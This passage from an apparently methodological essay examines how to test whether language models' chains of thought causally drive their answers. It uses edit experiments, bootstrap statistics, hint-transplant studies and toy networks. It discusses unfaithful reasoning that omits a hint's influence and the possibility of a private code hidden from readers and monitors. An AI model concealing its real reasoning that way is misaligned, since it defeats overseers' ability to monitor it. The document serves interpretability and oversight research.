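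Asvin G. and Lindsey found direct evidence that the two responses have different mechanisms. After Llama had written its answer about haggis, they replaced its stored results for the open question with those for a question about haggis. The opening now matched the question, and the probability that Llama would report a prefill fell below 1% on four topics and to 16% on the fifth. When they applied only the part of this change that tracked surprise and entropy, Llama's verdict stayed the same, but applying the rest reversed it. Llama's report therefore relied on a comparison between the question and the answer, separate from the signals of surprise.

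An edit may change the answer or confidence of the model that wrote the chain, even if that model classifies the edited chain as normal. To check for this, the researcher can compare the answer probabilities from the original, placebo and edited chains.

Experimenters should ask a model about tampering after it has answered, or in a separate run. Wang and colleagues found that warning Claude Opus 4.5 in advance raised its resistance to opposing passages by 17 to 45 points. Warning only one of the two models could therefore create a writer-reader gap by itself, and warning both would test how they treat text they have reason to distrust.

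## Calculating the difference between writer and reader, and what it shows

### A worked example

In an invented experiment, a writer and a reader answer the same 200 questions. Without a chain, the writer can solve 140 of them but not the other 60. The table shows how many of each model's answers differ from those it gave with the original chain.

| Questions | Writer, material edit | Writer, placebo | Reader, material edit | Reader, placebo |
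|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 that the writer solves unaided | 6 | 5 | 87 | 14 |
| 60 that it does not | 30 | 3 | 33 | 6 |
| All 200 | 36 | 8 | 120 | 20 |

Over all 200 questions, the net sensitivities and the gap are:

- Writer: 36/200 − 8/200 = 18% − 4% = 14 points
- Reader: 120/200 − 20/200 = 60% − 10% = 50 points
- Writer-reader gap: 50 − 14 = 36 points

The whole gap between the reader and the writer comes from the 140 questions that the writer can solve alone. On those, net sensitivity is (6 − 5)/140 = 0.7% for the writer and (87 − 14)/140 = 52.1% for the reader, a gap of about 51 points. On the 60 questions that the writer can't solve alone, it is 45% for both, (30 − 3)/60 for the writer and (33 − 6)/60 for the reader. The overall gap is the weighted average of the two, 0.7 × 51.4 + 0.3 × 0 = 36 points, which is why the reader seems to depend on the text more than three times as much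 as the writer in the overall figures.

The whole gap therefore comes from questions where the writer had another way to reach its answer. Its size also depends on the mix of questions. If the set had contained 60 questions the writer could solve alone and 140 it couldn't, the same rates would have produced a gap of about 15 points.

This split doesn't account for which questions the reader can solve without a chain. Suppose it can solve only 50 of the 140 that way, and the counts divide as follows.

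| Questions that the writer solves unaided | Writer, material edit | Writer, placebo | Reader, material edit | Reader, placebo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that the reader also solves | 2 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 14 points |
| 90 that the reader does not | 4 | 3 | 75 | 9 | 72 points |

Most of the gap now comes from questions on which the writer could check the text and the reader couldn't. This difference in ability would produce a gap even if both models treated their reasoning in the same way. The fairest comparison uses only the 50 questions that both models can solve. The gap on those questions is 14 points, which comes from a handful of answers.

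### How certain the gap is

A different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different gap. Resampling the questions, a method called the bootstrap, estimates how different:

1. For each question, subtract the writer's score from the reader's. (A score is 1 if only the material edit changed the answer, −1 if only the placebo did, and otherwise 0.)
2. Draw 200 questions at random from the 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
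3. Average the differences for the questions drawn.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

All the answers to a question have to be kept together when calculating confidence intervals, because they tend to change together. The totals in the example don't show how the answers change together. If the changes were unrelated within each group of questions, the 95% intervals would be roughly 26 to 46 points for the overall gap, 41 to 62 for the 140 questions and −20 to +20 for the 60. The gap of zero among the 60 is therefore weak evidence that the two models respond equally. If the 30 questions on which the edit changed the writer's answer were all among the 33 on which it changed the reader's, the last interval would narrow to about −11 to +11.

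A researcher who samples ten answers to each question should average those ten before resampling. Treating the answers as 2,000 separate questions would make the interval far too narrow. If several questions share a template and differ only in their numbers, the researcher should resample whole templates rather than individual questions. The interval still doesn't account for the choice of reader, which can change the gap more than the choice of questions does.

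McNemar's test is a common alternative for paired results. It uses only the items on which two yes-or-no outcomes differ, and Zaman and Srivastava used it to compare faithfulness measures on the same explanations. It can compare how often the material edit changed each model's answer, but it can't test the difference between writer and reader, because calculating that difference also involves subtracting two placebo results.

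### Four patterns of answers

On any one question, a valid edit can move both models, only one, or neither. In the table, a model "moves" if the edit changes its answer to the one that the edited text implies and the placebo does not.

| Pattern | Tempting conclusion | Other explanations | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reader moves | The writer did not use its reasoning | The writer corrected the error or had a second route; the reader follows whatever it reads | Compare questions that both models solve alone, and give both models edited chains by a third model |
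| Only the writer moves | The text has a meaning that only the writer can use | The reader is better at the problem and recalculates; unfamiliar text leads it to start again | Check whether the original chain helps the reader on questions it can't solve alone |
| Both move | Both models work through the steps | Both copy the last figure in the text | Edit an earlier step and stop the text before any later result |
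| Neither moves | The reasoning is decoration | The edit left the old answer in place; both models recalculate | Give a model the edited text without the question and see what answer it implies |

The control in the last row requires a chain that makes sense without the question. For example, a model can reach 41 from "3 boxes of 12 eggs make 46. 5 break, so" alone. If the model still answers 31, something in the text must reveal the original result. If it answers 41, the edit worked, and both models must have overridden it when they had the question.

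The net sensitivities don't determine how often each pattern occurs. In the invented experiment, the material edit changed only the reader's answer on between 81 and 87 of the 140 questions, depending on how the writer's 6 changes overlap with the reader's 87. The range is much wider for the other 60 questions. The edit may have changed both models' answers on 30 questions and only the reader's on 3, or it may have changed both on 3, only the reader's on 30 and only the writer's on 27. The gap is zero in both cases, even though the models respond almost identically in the first and hardly ever respond to the same edit in the second. The counts for each pattern are therefore worth publishing along with the gap.

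Single answers can also put a question in the wrong row by chance, so it helps to repeat each condition.

### Does a gap show that the writer never used its reasoning?

The case for this conclusion is strongest when the gap remains after all the controls. Suppose the reader is as able as the writer, the comparison covers only questions that both can solve alone, and both models get the same text in the same position, followed by the same cue. The reader's answers confirm that the edited text leads to a different result, and the placebo rules out a general disturbance. The argument is that if the writer had been taking its answers from the text, the edit should have changed them. Since they did not change, they must have come from elsewhere. In some experiments, a probe predicts a model's answer before the model has written any reasoning, which makes this more plausible.

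The argument depends on the writer treating damaged text the same way as sound text, which it may not do. Three hypothetical processes for answering the egg question illustrate the problem.

| How the writer gets its answer | Answer from the original chain | Answer from the edited chain |
|---|---|---|
| Works from the question and disregards the chain | 31 | 31 |
| Takes 36 from the chain, but recalculates if the figure conflicts with the question | 31 | 31 |
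| Takes whatever figure the chain gives | 31 | 41 |

Editing the written reasoning identifies a writer that copies whatever figure appears there. It can't distinguish a writer that ignores the reasoning from one that normally uses it but can reach the answer another way when the reasoning is damaged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answer stays the same 98% of the time if the writer ignores the reasoning, 95% if it uses the reasoning but has a fallback, and 10% if it uses the reasoning and has no fallback. An unchanged answer then multiplies the odds that the writer ignores the reasoning by about ten relative to use without a fallback (0.98/0.10), but by only 1.03 relative to use with one (0.98/0.95). More questions of the same kind would help little, because a small error in the 98% or 95% estimate could reverse the second comparison.

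An open correction or a fall in confidence shows that the writer processed the altered text and that the text had some influence. Neither response proves that the writer would have taken 36 from an unaltered chain, since it might process a step only to check it.

The reader's side of the comparison also has a weakness, because a reader may follow almost any text. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, even GPT-OSS-20B, which did as well without a chain of thought as with its own, lost accuracy when it read the smallest model's chains. Once a reader's answers have confirmed that an edit works, a larger gap between reader and writer is no further evidence about the writer.

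The result supports only the claim that the writer could answer that question without the text the researcher altered. It doesn't show that the writer never used the text, because a model may use its written reasoning when it is intact and still reach the same answer when part of it is changed.

For the 140 easy questions in the example, the question-only baseline already showed that the chain was unnecessary. The edits also show that a wrong figure in the chain rarely changes the writer's answer. For the other 60, the writer's net sensitivity of 45 points shows that the altered steps often affected its answers, regardless of what the reader did.

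To show that the writer never used the text, a researcher would have to find that the writer's answers and their probabilities stay the same under many different edits, including errors the writer might plausibly have made itself. Even then, the writer might have detected each error and completely overridden it, so the researcher would also need evidence from inside the model.

### Removing a hint and keeping the reasoning

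An experiment in *Thought Branches* avoids differences between models by giving a chain back to the model that wrote it, with one change to the question. The experiment used DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B and multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. The model answered each question 100 times without a hint and 100 times with a hint in favour of a wrong option, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The researchers kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of answers choosing the hinted option by at least 10 percentage points.

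For each problem, they picked one chain of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence in turn, placed the text before the cut after the same question without the hint, and had the same model continue 100 times from each cut. The model's abilities and writing style were unchanged and the hint was gone, so any remaining pull towards the hinted answer had to come from the transplanted sentences.

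The share of hinted answers rose as the transplanted part grew longer, usually gradually rather than with a jump at one decisive sentence. The reasoning was also not obviously wrong enough for the model to abandon it immediately without the hint. *Thought Branches* calls this "nudged reasoning", in which a hint influences many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. In the full collection of chains, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had a hint.

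The text itself therefore carried the bias, even though a reader would find no mention of its source. This is hard to square with the idea that such chains are justifications with no role in producing the answer. It doesn't show that the text was the hint's only route to the answer in the original run. Separating the routes requires comparing three rates:

- **Total effect of the hint** = hinted answers with the hint and a chain written under it − hinted answers with neither
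- **Effect carried by the text** = hinted answers with that chain but no hint − hinted answers with neither

If the three rates were, hypothetically, 60%, 45% and 10%, the text alone would account for 35 of the 50 points. A proper estimate would require a random sample of the chains written under the hint, but the researchers hand-picked one chain per problem because it led to the hinted answer. A chain that happened to argue for the same wrong option without a hint would probably have had a similar effect. Transplanting such chains as a control would show how much of the bias comes from the hint. The last sentences of a chain may also state the answer, so the rise near the end may be partly copying.

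Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reached a similar conclusion with other models and questions. Using mediation analysis, which separates the routes in much the same way, they found that a chain can pass on part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint. They argue that many chains labelled unfaithful are only incomplete, because a short text can't list everything that influenced an answer.

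In the main experiments, at least 80% of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with a chain of thought that did not mention the hint. Yet replacing such chains with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. The chains evidently affected some answers, but because this test replaces the whole chain, it can't show which part mattered.

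Their other argument for incompleteness is weaker. They sampled 128 chains per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* chains would mention the hint. If *n* chains led to the hinted answer and *c* of those mentioned it, the chance is:

**1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)**

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. For Gemma-3-4B with a professor's hint, the average chance that at least one chain mentioned the hint was close to 90% at *k* = 16. The formula gives 84% even if only 10 of 100 chains mention the hint, so the result shows that the model can mention it, but not that the one chain a user sees will. Sampling more chains made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares.

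*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) addresses the more practical question of whether chains contain enough information for developers to monitor a model, and its experiments suggest that they might. A chain could meet that standard even if it left out some influences on the model's answer, or if the model could have reached the answer without it.

### Small models with a known way of reasoning

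Researchers can't observe a large model's true process, but they can come closer to observing it in small models built for the purpose. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small networks from scratch on sums with one written step. The numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again, so −1 becomes 96, as in "2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96".

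The test replaces the first number in the written step with a random one. For example, if 18 becomes 28, the step leads to 9. The networks responded in three ways, shown here in idealized form.

| Mode | Source of the answer | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | The written step | 9 |
| Skip-step | The original sum | 96 |
| Mixed | Both, if they agree | Close to a random number |

To recognise the mixed mode, a researcher needs to count both how often the answer changes and how often it follows the edit. If a network picks at random from 97 numbers, its answer will differ from 96 about 99% of the time but match the implied 9 only about 1% of the time. Counting only changed answers would group it with the stepwise networks, while counting only answers that follow the edit would group it with the skip-step ones. Neither description fits, because the network is responding to the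 conflict between the two parts.

The mode a network reached depended on errors that Wang and colleagues added to its training data. With errors in 10% of the written steps and 1% of the original sums, the network went from stepwise through mixed to skip-step during training. With errors in 10% of each, it stayed in the mixed mode. It continued to use the written steps when they were more reliable than the original sums. When the original sum was harder to solve in one go, it also took more errors in the steps before networks began to skip them. This fits the split in the worked example, where the writer depended on its chain for the questions it couldn't solve alone.

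The study also tests whether artificial edits affect a network in the same way as its own mistakes. For these networks, at least, the effects were much the same. Under the training conditions where a network followed random edits, it also seldom reached the right answer after writing a wrong step itself. Once errors in the written steps passed a threshold, both edits and natural mistakes had much less influence.

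Even here, we can't tell from the answers alone that a network never used the step. A perfect skip-step network gives the same answer for every value of the step, but so would a network that reads the step, detects a conflict and recalculates. To look for this checking, Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on consistent and inconsistent chains. The difference rose sharply as the network entered the mixed mode and fell later in training, which suggests that checking became less important as the network shifted to skipping the step.

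These networks have three layers and are given only one kind of sum, with a single intermediate step, so the thresholds don't apply to language models. The study's experiment on shortcuts is hard to use. It reports that edits changed more answers when a shortcut was available and takes this as a sign of more skipping, but by its own definition, edits should change fewer answers when there is more skipping.

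### Known processes in larger models

With full-size language models, researchers can only try to set up a known process. Zaman and Srivastava planted false facts in models for *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, and they also had to check whether the edits had worked. If they had, the explanation that matched an edited model's facts should have been more predictable to that model than the other explanation. It nearly always was for the fact-checking questions, but less than half the time for the analogies. A measure's low score on the analogies may therefore be due to failed edits rather than a flaw in the measure.

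On questions that need several facts, where the set-up worked better, no measure did significantly better than guessing. Using larger models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, brought no consistent improvement. Zaman and Srivastava call paraphrasing the most reliable measure in an early version of their paper, but rank filler tokens first overall in the published abstract. These results give little support for calling an editing score a measure of faithfulness.

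*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) has a model either solve a mathematics problem or justify an answer it has been given. It keeps solutions only when they are correct, so both kinds of chain end with the same answer. Classifiers trained on internal activity could tell the two kinds apart in all seven open models tested, while classifiers given only surface features of the text stayed near chance for five of the seven. The signal was weakest in models distilled from reasoning models.

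Pairs like these would make a good trial for the writer-reader test. If the test detects unused reasoning, editing a justification should affect the model's answer less than editing a solution. The trial would be imperfect because a model told to justify an answer may work differently from one that does so unprompted. Also, once the instruction is removed, the model might follow either chain simply because it is in the context.

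### People misjudge which steps matter

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* tested how well people can pick out the important steps in a chain by reading it, without such checks. Its 80 participants, all with a degree and English as their first language, read chains by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on primary-school mathematics problems. In each of 50 questions, they saw one step, the beginning of a changed version of it, and four earlier steps. They had to choose the earlier step whose removal had caused the change.

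The participants averaged 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best scored 48%. A technical background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Participants did better on DeepSeek-R1's chains (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). Even when at least half of them chose the same step, which happened on 25 questions, that step was right only 40% of the time.

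One example suggests why the task was so hard. The problem was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the later step was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The step that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Removing the step changed what the model wrote next, but may not have changed the calculation or the answer. The low score therefore shows that people misjudge how one sentence leads to another, but not that they would be equally bad at seeing that a total of 46 eggs leads to 41.

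In an editing test, a researcher can often tell what an edited calculation implies by reading it, but not which steps will affect the model's answer. Editing only the steps that look important could miss others that do affect it, so the researcher should also edit some that look like filler.

### Self-consistency and faithfulness

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue that all tests that change the text and compare answers measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's outputs agree with each other, rather than whether an explanation describes what happens inside the model. A model could produce matching answers and explanations through entirely separate internal processes. Parcalabescu and Frank ran several such tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, and the results differed widely, which would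 be surprising if the tests all measured one property.

They are right about faithfulness, but causal dependence is a narrower claim, and changing the text tests it directly. The researcher can establish that changing 36 to 46 made the difference without knowing how the model turned 46 into 41.

They object that the inserted-error test assumes the model needs its chain. In the worked example, the writer needed its chain on only 60 of the 200 questions. Researchers can detect this problem with a question-only baseline, but they can't use it to tell whether the writer relied on its chain for questions it could also answer without one.

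Parcalabescu and Frank also describe self-consistency as a necessary condition for faithfulness. But passing this test isn't necessary for faithfulness if ignoring an inserted mistake counts as a failure. A writer that worked from its original chain and then corrected the inserted 46 would fail, even though the original chain may have accurately described its reasoning.

Their alternative, CC-SHAP, needs no edits. It estimates how much each word of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two. This comes closer to the model's workings, but it has not proved more dependable. Zaman and Srivastava applied it to chains in their tests with false facts. On the analogies, where the models often did not adopt the false facts, it picked out the right explanation 93.9% of the time with Gemma and 31.8% with Qwen. On the other three sets, its accuracy ranged from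 49.0% to 59.8%.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, agrees that editing tests can be seen as tests of self-consistency. It proposes using such measures as training targets, which could weaken them as tests. If training rewarded a model for changing its answer whenever its chain changed, its net sensitivity would rise, but the chain might still leave out the same influences as before.

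### Could the writer be using a private code?

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) raise a more radical objection in *State over Tokens*. They compare a language model to a person whose memory is wiped every ten seconds and who can add one word to a whiteboard each time. The notes have to be useful to that person in the next round, but they needn't describe the thinking behind them, and an outsider may misread them. They argue that reasoning text likewise stores the state of a calculation for the model that wrote it, and that its ordinary English meaning may be irrelevant.

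They illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number comes from multiplying pairs of earlier ones and adding the products. The sixth is 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42. A program could instead write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24 if it subtracted 10 from each number before using it and added 10 to each new result. Its notes would be wrong if read literally, but the program could still use them to work out the next number.

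If language models used their written reasoning in a way that differs from its ordinary English meaning, it would undermine the use of a second model. The reader's answer would show what an edit means in ordinary English, so a gap between the two models' answers could come from a difference in interpretation.

Giving a reader the original chain provides a check for a private code. A reader that took the coded Catalan numbers literally would calculate 11×24 + 11×15 + 12×12 + 15×11 + 24×11 = 1,002, and the failure would be obvious before anyone edited the chain. Readers usually do much better with actual chains. Aggarwal and colleagues' readers nearly always reached the writer's answer from intact chains on primary-school mathematics, and rewording the start of a chain hardly affected accuracy in Lanham and colleagues' tests. We would expect neither result if the chains were written in a private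 code, at least for short calculations.

Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on huge amounts of ordinary text may lead models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense. A chain that helps a reader may also carry information that only the writer can use, and long chains on hard problems may leave more room for it. One sign of such information would be that a chain helps its writer much more than it helps an equally able reader, and that the writer's advantage disappears after a faithful paraphrase.

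Their framework is also consistent with the distinction between text a model can do without and text it doesn't use. The model's context contains the problem as well as its notes, so a model that normally reads its last note can still go back to "3 boxes of 12 eggs" when somebody changes 36 to 46.
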